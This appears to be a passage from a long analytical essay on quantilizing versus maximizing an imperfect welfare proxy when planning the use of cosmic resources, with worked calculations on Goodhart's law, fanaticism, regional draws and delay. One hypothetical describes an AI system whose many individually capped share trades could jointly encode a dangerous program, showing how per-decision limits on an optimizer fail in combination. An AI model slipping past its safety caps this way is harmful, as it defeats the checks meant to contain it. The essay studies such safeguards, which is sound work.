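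But the Saturation View could also increase the loss. If the map of possible experiences is enormous, even a wide variety of joyful human lives covers only a small part of it, and the best future would include minds that are nothing like ours. MacAskill accepts this and concludes that the target is very narrow. Planners who used a cautious γ made up of familiar human societies might miss most of the possible value, however many times they drew from it.

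### Objections to valuing variety

One objection is that variety seems valuable in itself only because it is usually useful, both for learning and exploring and as a sensible precaution for anyone unsure what is good. Forethought answers with a thought experiment about a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything people have yet felt. A civilization never creates it because it repeats a very slightly better moment forever. MacAskill finds this a tremendous loss. Critics could reply that this sense of loss comes from a habit of valuing new experiences for their usefulness, and the thought experiment doesn't rule that out.

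He also argues that someone who could live for an extraordinarily long time would probably prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. But copies, unlike one person's repeated experiences, are separate individuals, and each may care only about how good its own life is. A happy person who learned that an identical life had existed elsewhere would hardly conclude that their own was worth less.

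The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that replacing the uniform world with the varied one makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replied that any theory on which art or nature has value in itself can also favor a change that benefits nobody. He also suggested treating all lives as parts of one life. A person who chooses variety has some moments that are less good than they could have been, but the life as a whole is richer.

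Another problem is that the value of a new life can depend on lives it doesn't affect. It seems odd that planners should study ancient Egypt, or distant aliens, before deciding whom to create. In its draft, Forethought answers that each experience affects only a tiny part of the map, so the past would rarely matter. It also argues that if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to create something new instead.

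MacAskill considers extremely bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. If there is also a limit to how bad suffering can make a world, then adding more of one kind of suffering to a world that already contains enough of it makes that world almost no worse. Adding any amount of it could then be acceptable for the sake of one barely good life. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. A planner who used such a theory as a proxy might accept a plan that repeated the same misery across a billion galaxies, because most of the copies would barely lower the plan's score.

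The theory could avoid this by adding up suffering without a limit, but then a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome would outweigh near certainty of a wonderful one. MacAskill argues that every theory with a lower limit on value has a similar problem if it ranks options by their expected value. An astronomically low limit would confine the problem to worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies. Such worlds are very unusual, but plans for cosmic resources are among the few that could create them.

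## When does quantilizing beat maximizing in expected value?

A quantilizer gives up some value if the proxy is accurate, but it is less likely to pick a plan on which the proxy fails. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the plan that scores highest on the proxy is to fail. Planners who care only about expected value (the probability-weighted average of possible outcomes) can calculate the break-even point with a short formula, which does not come from the quantilization literature.

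### The break-even point

Let the best plan be worth 1 and an empty universe 0. Three numbers then matter: the share *m* of the best plan's value that a quantilizer keeps if the proxy is accurate, the chance *p* that the plan with the top score is a failure, and the true value *L* of that plan if it fails. The maximizer gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and *L* with probability *p*, so its expected value is 1 − *p* × (1 − *L*). If we ignore the quantilizer's own small risk of failure, its expected value is *m*. Quantilizing is therefore better when

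*p* > (1 − *m*)/(1 − *L*).

The numerator is what the quantilizer gives up if the proxy is right, and the denominator is what the maximizer loses if its plan fails. The table uses the values of *m* for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 under the three distributions discussed earlier.

| How value is spread under γ | Share kept (*m*) | Break-even *p* if failure is worthless (*L* = 0) | Break-even *p* if failure is as bad as success is good (*L* = −1) |
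|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Bell curve | 0.79 | 21% | 10.5% |
| Pareto | 0.0004 | 99.96% | 49.98% |

With the Pareto distribution, quantilizing rarely beats maximizing in expected value if failure has zero value. If failure is as bad as success is good, quantilizing does better once the chance that maximizing fails reaches about 50 percent, but at that point maximizing is no better than leaving the galaxies empty.

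The quantilizer's own risk of failure usually changes the break-even point only a little. If the quantilizer fails with probability *r*, and failure also yields *L*, the break-even point rises to (1 − *m* + *r* × (*m* − *L*))/(1 − *L*). For the bell curve with *L* = 0 and *r* = 1 percent, it rises from 21 percent to 21.8 percent.

The risk of failure matters much more when failure would be far worse than success would be good. If *L* is −1,000,000 and *r* is 0.01 percent, the break-even *p* is also almost exactly 0.01 percent, so the better rule is the one that fails less often. But the quantilizer's expected value is still about −99, so planners would do better to leave the resources unused.

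### Why a spectacular score is suspicious

Planners can't estimate *p* once and use that estimate for every *m*, because the two are connected. When one plan scores far above the rest, *m* is low, but *p* is high because such scores often come from errors.

Suppose one plan in a million under γ has a broken score, and one broken score in 1,000 is as high as the score of the best genuine plan. Then one plan in a billion has a broken score that high. On the bell curve, about one plan in two billion genuinely reaches the same score, so a score that high is broken about 65 percent of the time. With the Pareto distribution, the figure is about 76 percent.

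If failures are worthless, the planners should quantilize under the bell curve, because 65 percent is well above 21 percent. They should maximize under the Pareto distribution, even though the top plan is more likely to be fake, because 76 percent is well below 99.96 percent. If failure is as bad as success is good, they should quantilize under both distributions.

Ordinary random error in the scores is enough to cause this (the regressional kind of Goodhart failure). Even when estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

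Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimated values have random errors of about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have random errors of about $100. If the errors follow bell curves, someone who takes the option with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about 90 percent of the time. On average, they will expect to gain about $99 but lose about $17. Picking at random from the five highest estimates, as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would, loses about $1.50 on average, and picking at random from all ten options loses $5.

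Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about how valuable such options usually are. If the chooser believes that values center on zero with a spread of about $20, they should multiply an estimate with a typical error of σ dollars by 400/(400 + σ²). A careful estimate of $12 stays near $12, but a very noisy estimate of $96 shrinks to less than $4. After this adjustment, the chooser picks one of the good options more than 99 percent of the time.

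The remedy depends on knowing how unreliable each estimate is. If the chooser thinks the wild estimates have errors of about $10 instead of $100, the chooser shrinks them by only a fifth and picks a losing option about 89 percent of the time. Arbital warns that searching a very wide range of options will tend to find whatever flaws the prior has.

### Is the heavy tail made of value or of error?

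*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how the damage depends on very large errors. It treats the score as true value plus an independent error, and studies how true value changes as a chooser accepts a smaller and smaller top-scoring fraction of options.

| True value | Error | Average true value as the fraction shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
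| Evenly between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Rises, then falls back to that of a random plan |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Rises, then falls |

Goodhart's law is weak when selecting harder for a high score is useless but harmless, and strong when it does harm. Under the strong law, pushing the score to its limit can undo all the benefit of selecting.

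When true value is bounded and errors follow a power law, one suggested limit is that the chooser should accept no smaller a top fraction of plans than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all plans. That is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent for 0.99. Accepting only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of about 0.99995, and nobody could show that a welfare proxy is that accurate for untried plans.

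The limit is much looser when true value has a heavy tail too. In one of their examples, the errors have 1/256 the spread of true value, and average true value starts to fall only when the chooser accepts fewer than about one plan in 4 million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 accepts one plan in 100, which is far from that point.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the harm can be unlimited if the size of the errors depends on a plan's true value. In their construction, every plan's score is right on average, but worse plans have heavier-tailed errors. Beyond some point, selecting harder for high scores leads to worse and worse plans. The scores of minds in misery might behave this way if misery is harder to recognize in designed minds than happiness is.

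A simulation of an online content recommendation service compared 100,000 settings of an algorithm using a score that underestimated how addictive the content was. The score had a 0.8 correlation with true value, but the highest-scoring setting achieved less than 2 percent of the best true value.

A heavy tail in the scores could therefore be good or bad. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that if both value and error follow bell curves, a plan with a very high score probably has a fair amount of each. If both have heavy tails instead, its score is almost all value or almost all error, because one extreme number is more likely than two large ones.

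This can make harder selection worthwhile even if nearly every plan it finds is a fake, meaning a plan that scores high because of error and has only the true value of an ordinary plan. The table gives approximate results when errors follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and true value follows one with an index of 2 or 3.

| Plans that score above | Fakes (value index 2) | Average true value | Fakes (value index 3) | Average true value |
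|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 20 | 99.9% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 200 | 99.9999% | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 2,000 | Nearly all | 1.5 |

With an index of 2, raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000,000 cuts the share of genuine plans from one in 11 to one in 1,000, but the average true value rises a hundredfold. With an index of 3, genuine plans become rare too quickly for their higher value to make up for the fakes, and hard selection is no better than a random draw.

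Quantilizing beats maximizing when the odds that a plan is a fake grow faster than its score. The post states a general version and leaves the proof to a sequel. With heavy-tailed errors, extreme selection gains nothing if the tail of the errors is heavier than the tail of value by more than a linear factor (and somewhat more, for technical reasons). If extreme errors are rarer than under an exponential distribution, harder selection keeps raising expected value, either without limit or up to the highest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation between score and value among top plans turns negative whenever the errors have the heavier power law. But the constant in their formula has the sign they claim only if the two exponents differ by more than 1, which is the same linear factor.

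These results assume that error is independent of value. A reviewer of the post finds this implausible, because a proxy usually fails outside the domain it came from. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more lifeless copies of faces than people. If proxies fail this way, *p* might jump from nearly zero to nearly one as soon as a search reached unfamiliar plans, and no one could predict the jump from a table of past errors.

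### Why not correct the scores and then maximize?

Planners who can estimate *p* might not need to quantilize. If they think a plan is 76 percent likely to be a worthless fake, they can reduce its score by 76 percent and compare the plans again. If they correct every score until it equals the plan's expected true value given everything they know, no random draw can have a higher expected value than the top-scoring plan, because an average can't exceed the maximum. The break-even formula is consistent with this because it compares quantilizing with maximizing an uncorrected proxy.

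Correcting the scores also uses information that a quantilizer ignores. Suppose two plans both score 90, but one enlarges a society that people know well and the other fills galaxies with an untested kind of computer. If both are equally likely under γ and both fall in the top fraction that the quantilizer samples from, it picks them equally often. A planner who maximizes expected value can lower the untested plan's score.

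Stuart Armstrong develops this view in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. He imagines an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 features of the world. People care about 105 of these features. The agent knows five of them but doesn't know which of the remaining 1,000 features are the other 100. Spending has diminishing returns, and 200 units raise a feature to about 14. An agent that considers only the five known features spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest.

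If the agent instead maximizes the expected average of the 105 features people care about, it spreads its spending. A feature with a 1 in 10 chance of mattering gets a tenth of the weight of a known one. If a feature's level is the square root of the spending on it, the known features reach about 8.2 and each of the others about 0.8. The average over the 105 features rises from 0.67 to 1.17.

Armstrong then makes some features take far more resources to improve and supposes that the outcome is only as good as the worst of the features that matter. With 40 such features, there is about a 99 percent chance that people care about at least one, so the agent improves every feature, including those 40. The agent is cautious here because it maximizes expected value, without any limit on optimization. But Armstrong concedes that somebody has to supply the list of features, and that the agent may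 not know whether people want more or less of something.

Planners might know only that maximizing the proxy tends to end badly. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong shows that even this can change which plan is best. Suppose a default plan scores 0, a moderate plan 6 and an extreme plan 10. The default's score is correct, but the other two scores are either both too high or both too low, with equal probability. The error is 2 for the moderate plan and 20 for the extreme one. The errors cancel on average, so the planners choose the extreme plan. If they then learn that maximizing the proxy is worse than the default, they can rule out the case in which the scores are too low. The moderate plan is now worth 4 and the extreme one −10, so they choose the moderate plan.

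A commenter pointed out that this settles little. Suppose another extreme plan scores 9.9 and its error, also 20 in either direction, is independent of the first plan's. After learning that the first plan is bad, the planners still give this one an expected value of 9.9, so they choose it. They could add a rule that any plan with too high a score is probably worse than the default, but the commenter suspects that this might just be a complicated way to describe a satisficer.

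An extreme plan isn't always a mistake, either. *When Goodharting is optimal*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns a slightly higher probability to the left square being the one that matters, so it goes left and stays there forever. Before knowing which square the robot would favor, supporters of either square would prefer this policy to alternating, which would waste time in the middle. A hedonist and someone who values satisfied preferences could accept a similar gamble over the galaxies if a compromise would waste most of them. But if a compromise achieved 70 percent of what each wanted, it would have higher expected value unless the planners put more than 70 percent probability on one theory.

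Armstrong thinks people needn't worry too much about maximizing an average of theories if certain conditions hold. The true theory must be among those considered, and its probability must not be unfairly low. The theories must be on a comparable scale, and the average must reflect any diminishing returns. He thinks giving the true theory a fair probability is the hardest condition to meet. If what is good for people is complicated, planners who favor simple theories will tend to give the true one too little probability.

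### What if nobody has thought of the failure?

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a post that responds to Armstrong, argues that an average of imperfect proxies is another imperfect proxy. Averaging can also favor a plan that is worth nothing on the true theory. Suppose ten theories have equal weight, and one is true. Plan A is worth 80 on all ten, while plan B is worth 90 on the nine false theories and nothing on the true one. The average favors plan B, by 81 to 80. A theory's weight sets the rate at which planners trade it against the others, but doesn't reserve any resources for it. In the worst case, a theory needs more than half the weight to be sure of influencing the choice.

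Armstrong replies that this worst case applies if value is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key good would greatly reduce value, the planners can include that in each theory, and maximizing the average will then avoid plans that sacrifice it. Theories that people find plausible also tend to agree about a lot, which makes it harder to satisfy nine of them while completely failing the tenth.

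A more serious problem is that the planners' list of possibilities might not include the truth. The case for maximizing expected value assumes that their probabilities cover whatever could go wrong, but the world is much more complicated than any model they could write down. Experience can correct errors that planners make often, but not errors about extreme plans they have never tried.

The planners could assign some probability to failures they haven't imagined. If they give the top plan a 5 percent chance of failing for an unknown reason, then by the break-even formula quantilizing has the higher expected value when value is spread evenly, but not when it follows the bell curve or the Pareto distribution. So expected value can still account for unknown failures, although the planners have to guess how likely they are.

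They must also think that unknown failures affect the top plan more than the rest, since quantilizing can't reduce a risk that every plan in γ shares. The optimizer's curse is a reason to suspect the top plan in particular, even with corrected scores, because maximizing those scores favors plans whose correction was too small.

Planners who find any single guess arbitrary could use a set of probabilities instead. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) describes several rules for choosing with such a set, including maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

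Suppose the planners are sure only that *p* is between 1 and 60 percent, and that failure is worthless. Maximizing then guarantees an expected value of 0.4. On the bell curve, quantilizing guarantees 0.79, so maximin favors it. With the Pareto distribution, quantilizing guarantees only 0.0004, so even maximin, a cautious rule, favors maximizing. If *p* could be as high as 100 percent, maximizing would guarantee nothing, and maximin would favor quantilizing for a guarantee of 0.0004, even though maximizing would have an expected value of 0.99 if *p* were 1 percent.

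Another rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. On the bell curve, maximizing is better when *p* is 1 percent and quantilizing is better when it is 60 percent, so the rule allows either.

Armstrong thinks planners should avoid worst-case rules altogether. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he argues that anyone with a good reason to use such a rule can instead include that reason in the average and weigh it against other considerations, which a worst-case rule doesn't allow. He imagines a trillion trillion features, where people need to keep only one above zero but nobody knows which. A worst-case rule treats all of them as essential. If one has already fallen below zero, a planner following the rule will sacrifice nearly everything else for a minute chance of raising it again.

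One commenter replied with a case where worst-case reasoning makes sense. An opponent has mined some of the roads between two towns, and a driver can't predict which. Since the opponent chose the roads to do the most damage, the driver should prepare for the worst placement and pick a route at random. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* makes the same point about adversarial failures in general, and notes that quantilization is such a random strategy.

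This supports worst-case reasoning if rival groups are trying to exploit the welfare proxy, for example by designing minds that seem happier than they are. The support is weaker when the planners are only searching for high scores. Their search favors plans that the proxy overrates but, unlike an opponent, doesn't tend to favor the most harmful plans. Taylor's proof that no rule gives a better guarantee is therefore a good reason to quantilize when facing an opponent, but a weaker one when the planners just don't know where the proxy is wrong.

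Using a quantilizer still requires probabilities. In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong points out that the best *q* may differ between two possible worlds. In one, any *q* below some level could be disastrous, and in the other, any *q* above a much lower level could waste most of the potential. No *q* suits both worlds, so the planners have to judge which is more likely.

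Planners can also combine the two approaches by correcting the proxy as well as they can and then quantilizing with the corrected scores. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, a correction that reduced the average hidden cost under γ from 0.005 to 0.00005 would lower the best *q* from 0.1 to 0.01. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* makes a similar point in favor of quantilization, that planners can safely optimize harder when they are more certain about what is valuable.

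### Tiny chances of vast value

Maximizing expected value discounts a suspicious claim only by its probability, which may not be enough if the claimed value is very large. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Suppose planners think there is a one in a million chance that a certain crystal contains a trillion times as much welfare per joule as a happy human life. The expected value of a universe of these crystals is about a million times that of a universe of happy people, so planners who maximize expected value should build the crystals, even though they are 99.9999 percent sure that the result will be worthless.

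One response is to distrust the probability estimate. A reader of *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay that defends maximizing expected value, said that in a real emergency it may be right to save one person for certain instead of taking a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. The 1 percent might be wrong, while near certainty usually rests on a clear reason. The estimate for the crystals is much more doubtful. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one in a million chance from one in a quintillion (10¹⁸), but the choice depends on which is right, because at one in a quintillion the crystals are worth only a millionth as much in expectation as the happy people.

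Discounting a theory's claimed value for doubt doesn't remove the problem, since a larger claim could make up for any particular discount. To avoid fanaticism, planners would have to make probability fall faster than the claimed value rises, or limit how much value any theory can claim. Armstrong's requirement of a comparable scale does the latter. Neth also notes that unbounded utility functions cause problems for decisions under uncertainty, and counts this as a reason to reject them.

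The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the fanatical conclusion because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that someone who always refuses such gambles has to make choices that are inconsistent or that depend absurdly on tiny differences in probability. Their choices may also depend on events they can't affect, such as how much welfare there is in other galaxies.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every way of weighing small chances of enormous value has a serious flaw. They start with a plan that is certain to produce some good outcome and repeatedly exchange it for one that would produce ten times as much value but is 1 percent less likely to succeed. Each exchange seems to be an improvement, but after 2,000 of them the chance of success is about two in a billion. Someone who accepts every exchange and concludes that the last plan is better than the first is reckless.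 Someone who stops along the way is timid, because they turn down an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only other option is to accept each exchange but deny that the last plan is better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

Finite resources make the sequence much shorter. Going from one flourishing galaxy to Ord's 20 billion takes a little more than ten tenfold steps, after which the chance of success is still about 90 percent. On a linear view, planners could accept all those steps without being fanatical. They would face tiny probabilities again if they took seriously theories on which the same matter could hold vastly more welfare, as with the crystals, or on which a civilization could create infinite value.

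Once a plan has the highest score, raising that score further doesn't make a quantilizer any more likely to pick it. If γ gives the crystals a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 builds them at most one time in 10 million, whether they would produce twice as much welfare as the next plan or a trillion times as much. This protects the planners when they give an absurd claim too much probability, but it would also make them pass up the crystals almost every time if the claim were certain to be true.

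## Should all the resources be committed by a single draw?

Planners could draw a single plan for all the galaxies within reach, or divide the galaxies into regions and draw a separate plan for each. Separate draws make losing everything at once much less likely, but they make it more likely that something goes wrong somewhere. They also weaken the quantilizer's guarantee, unless the regions have little effect on one another.

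### One draw for everything or one for each region

Suppose one plan in a million under γ is a failure and *q* is 0.01, so a draw fails at most one time in 10,000. If the harm in different regions simply adds up, the expected loss is at most 1/10,000 of the resources, or 2 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, however many draws the planners make.

The possible outcomes are very different, though. If failures are as common as the limit allows, a single draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing every galaxy and otherwise loses none. With a separate draw for each galaxy, the planners would almost certainly lose between 1.99 and 2.01 million galaxies.

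On a linear view, a single draw and separate draws are equally good. Someone who would be content with a million flourishing galaxies should prefer separate draws, which make that outcome practically certain. Separate draws also produce more variety, which counts in their favor on the Saturation View.

Other bounded views favor the single draw. On one view that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, the value of good things and the badness of bad things have separate limits, so a single star system of misery could eliminate half of the attainable value. If failed galaxies are full of suffering, separate draws would produce about 2 million of them, and on this view the future would be hardly better than extinction. A single draw would have a 99.99 percent chance of avoiding all of that suffering. The same reasoning applies to anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for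 a galaxy of misery.

Separate draws spread the risk only if the plans fail independently. If every plan in the top slice shares the same flaw, 20 billion draws are no safer than one.

### When plans interact

Plans that are harmless separately might cause harm in combination. MIRI mentions that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the cap on probability multiplies with each draw. A draw with *q* = 0.01 can make a plan 100 times as likely as it was under γ, so two draws can make a pair of plans 10,000 times as likely, and ten draws can make a set of ten plans 10²⁰ times as likely.

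In an extreme example, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and γ makes the two equally likely. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each trade the system is certain to make is only twice as likely as under γ, but a million such trades could encode a dangerous program that has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ under γ.

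Independent draws would be very unlikely to produce that program, because nothing coordinates them. The example shows only that a limit on each choice doesn't limit their combined harm. With cosmic plans, the danger might arise more simply, if ten settlements each made one harmless component of a weapon and trade brought the components together.

Planners could restore the original cap by choosing less aggressively in each region. They could also treat the ten regional plans as one large plan and make a single draw among the possible combinations. The table compares these methods using my own calculations, which assume that scores in each region are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first three rows, the regions are independent under γ.

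| Method for ten regions | Average score per region | Largest increase in any combination's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws, *q* = 0.01 | 0.995 | 10²⁰ times |
| Separate draws, *q* = 0.63 | 0.68 | 100 times |
| One draw among combinations, *q* = 0.01 | 0.74 | 100 times |
| One draw of a plan that all regions copy, *q* = 0.01 | 0.995 | 100 times |

Copying one plan everywhere seems to combine the advantages of both, but it needs a different γ, consisting only of uniform plans. Someone would have to vouch that such plans are safe when every region follows them.

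As the number of regions grows, drawing from the top 1 percent of combinations becomes barely better than choosing at random, because good and bad regional plans nearly cancel out in every combination. With 20 billion regions, the average score would be about 0.500005, compared with 0.5 for a random choice.

Planners who want both variety and strong selection therefore have to limit how regions can affect each other. If they could ensure that harm never required more than two regions acting together, selection would make each dangerous pair of plans at most 10,000 times as likely, however many regions there were.

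### When one failed region can ruin the others

Separate draws are much more dangerous if a failure can spread. Suppose each region has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing something that overruns all the others. With 100,000 independent regions, the chance that at least one does is about 99.995 percent. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, each region's risk would have to be about 1 in 10 million. With *q* = 0.01, failures would then have to be no more common than 1 in a billion under γ.

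*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* makes a similar argument about space settlement in general. It lists self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay as dangers that might destroy a galactic civilization. It argues that, with possibly hundreds of thousands of independent groups, one would almost inevitably create such a danger eventually, unless an extremely widespread and effective system of government prevented it.

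A single draw would reduce this risk if it came from a bad plan. It would help less if any settlement could start a disaster by accident or through the actions of a few people, because the risk would then depend more on the number of settlements than on the number of plans.

The expansion of space would keep some disasters from spreading everywhere. By Ord's figures, galaxies on opposite edges of the affectable universe are about 33 billion light years apart, twice as far as anything sent today could ever travel, so a disaster that began on one edge could never reach the other. But a disaster that began near Earth before the ships left could still ruin everything.

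### Repeated decisions with independent costs

Quantilal control extends quantilization to an agent that makes many decisions over time. Each decision affects the world's next state. Every state has a known score and a hidden cost that is never negative, and the total cost is an average over the states the agent passes through. The designers trust a reference policy, under which the average hidden cost is at most *k*.

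For each state, one can compare the share of time that the agent spends there with the share it would spend there under the reference policy. Let *t* be the largest of these ratios. By the same reasoning as for a single draw, the agent is guaranteed an average true value of at least

average score − *k* × *t*.

The quantilal policy is the one that maximizes this guarantee. It involves the same trade-off as choosing *q*, with *t* in place of 1/*q*, except that the agent can divide its time only in ways the world allows.

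Suppose a galaxy can contain either ordinary settlements, which score 0.5, or designed minds, which score 1. The reference policy runs designed minds 2 percent of the time, so its average score is 0.51. A policy that always runs designed minds runs them for 50 times as long.

| Average hidden cost (*k*) | Guarantee under the reference policy | Guarantee with designed minds all the time |
|---|---|---|
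| 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 |

The planners should switch completely to designed minds if *k* is below 0.01, and follow the reference policy if it is above 0.01.

An ordinary quantilizer that treated the whole history as one plan would almost never make this switch. If the reference policy chose independently each century, it would run designed minds for 1,000 centuries in a row in only about one in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ histories. Quantilal control allows the switch because it assumes that a century of designed minds does the same hidden harm whether it is the first or the thousandth.

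If we apply the method to regions instead of centuries, we must assume that the hidden harm in one galaxy doesn't depend on what the others contain. This assumption is reasonable if the danger is that a particular kind of hardware feels nothing, but false if settlements can combine to make a weapon, if one can conquer another, or if a second copy of a life is worth less than the first.

In principle, planners could avoid this assumption by letting each state describe all the galaxies at once. A state in which one settlement had overrun the rest could then have its own hidden cost. The time needed to compute the quantilal policy grows only polynomially with the number of states, so the method isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary maximizing. But even if each of 20 billion galaxies could be in only two conditions, there would be 2 to the power of 20 billion states. The planners would also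 need to know in advance how each action changes the state.

The averages in quantilal control can give less weight to later times, whereas many utilitarians think welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. This difference causes little trouble if the reference policy follows the same rule at all times, because the best guarantee then approaches a fixed value as the discount on later times approaches zero.

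### Spending a little at a time

The planners could also commit a small share of the resources, see what happens, improve the proxy and draw again. Neth proposes a similar strategy for imperfect proxies in general and calls it "chill optimization". The planners would maximize the best proxy they have, stop when true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy before continuing. They would only need to know whether true value is rising or falling.

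In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, planners who start with 3 units of each and stop as soon as beauty starts to fall get 99 percent of the best attainable value without measuring beauty. If they notice the decline too late, they end up worse off than when they started.

The strategy doesn't guarantee an improvement, because true value might fall from the start. Neth's main worry is that people may not be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, especially if it depends on things they can't measure, such as whether designed minds feel anything.

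Effects may also take time to appear. Suppose a flaw becomes visible after a century, and the planners double their committed resources every ten years. By the time they notice the flaw, they will have committed about 1,000 times as much as when they introduced it. To limit the damage, they would have to expand slowly enough that flaws appear before they commit much more, but they may not know how long flaws take to appear.

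Even a visible decline can be hard to interpret. Neth points out that true value might fall because of a natural disaster or an opponent's actions while the optimization was doing good. Planners might then abandon a good proxy. Or they might keep a poor proxy because they blame bad luck for the decline it caused. They might also have legal or institutional reasons to keep using a proxy after it has begun to fail.

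Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a more precise way to revise a proxy. Planners estimate how much true value each good would add per unit of resources, then build the new proxy from the goods with the highest and lowest estimates. In Neth's example, at 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, resources spent on beauty add four times as much value as resources spent on happiness, so the planners should shift toward beauty. Repeating this leads to the best attainable state under certain assumptions. But Neth objects that planners who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy, and that the method also requires planners to hold every other good constant, including those they can't measure.

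Stages can help even if trials miss some failures. Suppose half the plans in the top slice are good, 40 percent are failures that a small trial would reveal, and 10 percent are failures that no trial would reveal. If the planners reject every plan that fails its trial, the chance of failure drops from 50 percent to about 17 percent. However, hidden failures rise from 10 percent of the original slice to about 17 percent of the remaining plans. The trial is a further round of selection, so it weakens the quantilizer's cap with *q* = 0.01 from 100 to about 167.

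### What does waiting cost?

Trials take time, and resources go to waste in the meantime. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives could be lost this way. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, each century of delay loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. If we count only biological humans, with 10 billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential lives per second.

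Bostrom uses these figures to argue against haste, although they seem to favor it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of what they could produce. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate of loss, one part in 5 billion a year, the same reduction would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

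Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. A worthless plan that used up every galaxy would qualify. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use the term for failed or flawed expansion, although Bostrom used it for delay, which by his own argument is a smaller danger than flawed expansion.

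A trial can therefore be worth a very long wait. Suppose a plan has a 10 percent chance of failing and a trial would detect 90 percent of failures. A plan that passes then has about a 1.1 percent chance of failing. If the planners can replace any plan that doesn't pass, the trial is worth a delay of up to about 450 million years at Ord's rate, ignoring the time further trials would take.

This calculation assumes that the civilization survives the wait. If a civilization confined to one planet has a one in a million chance of destruction each year, waiting 10,000 years carries a risk of about 1 percent, while the expansion of space puts only 0.0002 percent of the resources out of reach. The danger at home would then be a much stronger reason to hurry than the loss of distant galaxies. It would favor settling a few places early and leaving the rest for later.

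Planners could also launch the ships first and choose a plan afterwards. If a ship left at 99 percent of the speed of light and a radio message followed 1,000 years later, the message would catch up after another 99,000 years, while the ship was still far short of the nearest large galaxy. Ships could secure distant resources without using them and wait for instructions. This would avoid much of the loss from delay, but it would work only if the ships' crews or computers still obeyed the message and nobody could forge one.

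Some utilitarians should not accept a long wait, because they care only about people who already exist or will exist anyway, and don't count the creation of new happy people as a benefit. Bostrom thinks there is a real chance, perhaps at least 1 percent, that some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies. These utilitarians would have to weigh the plan's safety against the people who would die of old age before it began, and even a thousand-year trial might lose nearly everything that matters to them.

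### Dividing the resources among moral theories

Planners could instead give each moral theory a share of the resources and let its supporters maximize their own measure of value. This would prevent any theory from losing everything because another had more support, or because an average of the theories favored a plan that was worthless by that theory's measure.

Suppose again that the planners give 50 percent credence to hedonism, 30 percent to satisfied preferences and 20 percent to a list of goods, and that the best plans under each theory are worthless under the other two. If they divide the resources in the same proportions, they will achieve at least 20 percent of the attainable value, provided that one of the three theories is right and each share is spent successfully. If they give everything to hedonism, they have an even chance of achieving nothing.

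The division has a lower expected value than giving everything to hedonism. On average, it achieves 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent of the attainable value, compared with 50 percent. A linear view under each theory would therefore favor the gamble on hedonism, and a sufficiently bounded view would favor the division. Trade between the groups could reduce the loss.

Dividing resources among known theories gives no share to a theory that nobody has thought of. Neth compares the goods in his model to people bargaining over fixed resources, and a proxy to a deal that leaves some of them out. Dividing the resources includes more goods in the deal, but not those that only an unknown theory recognizes.

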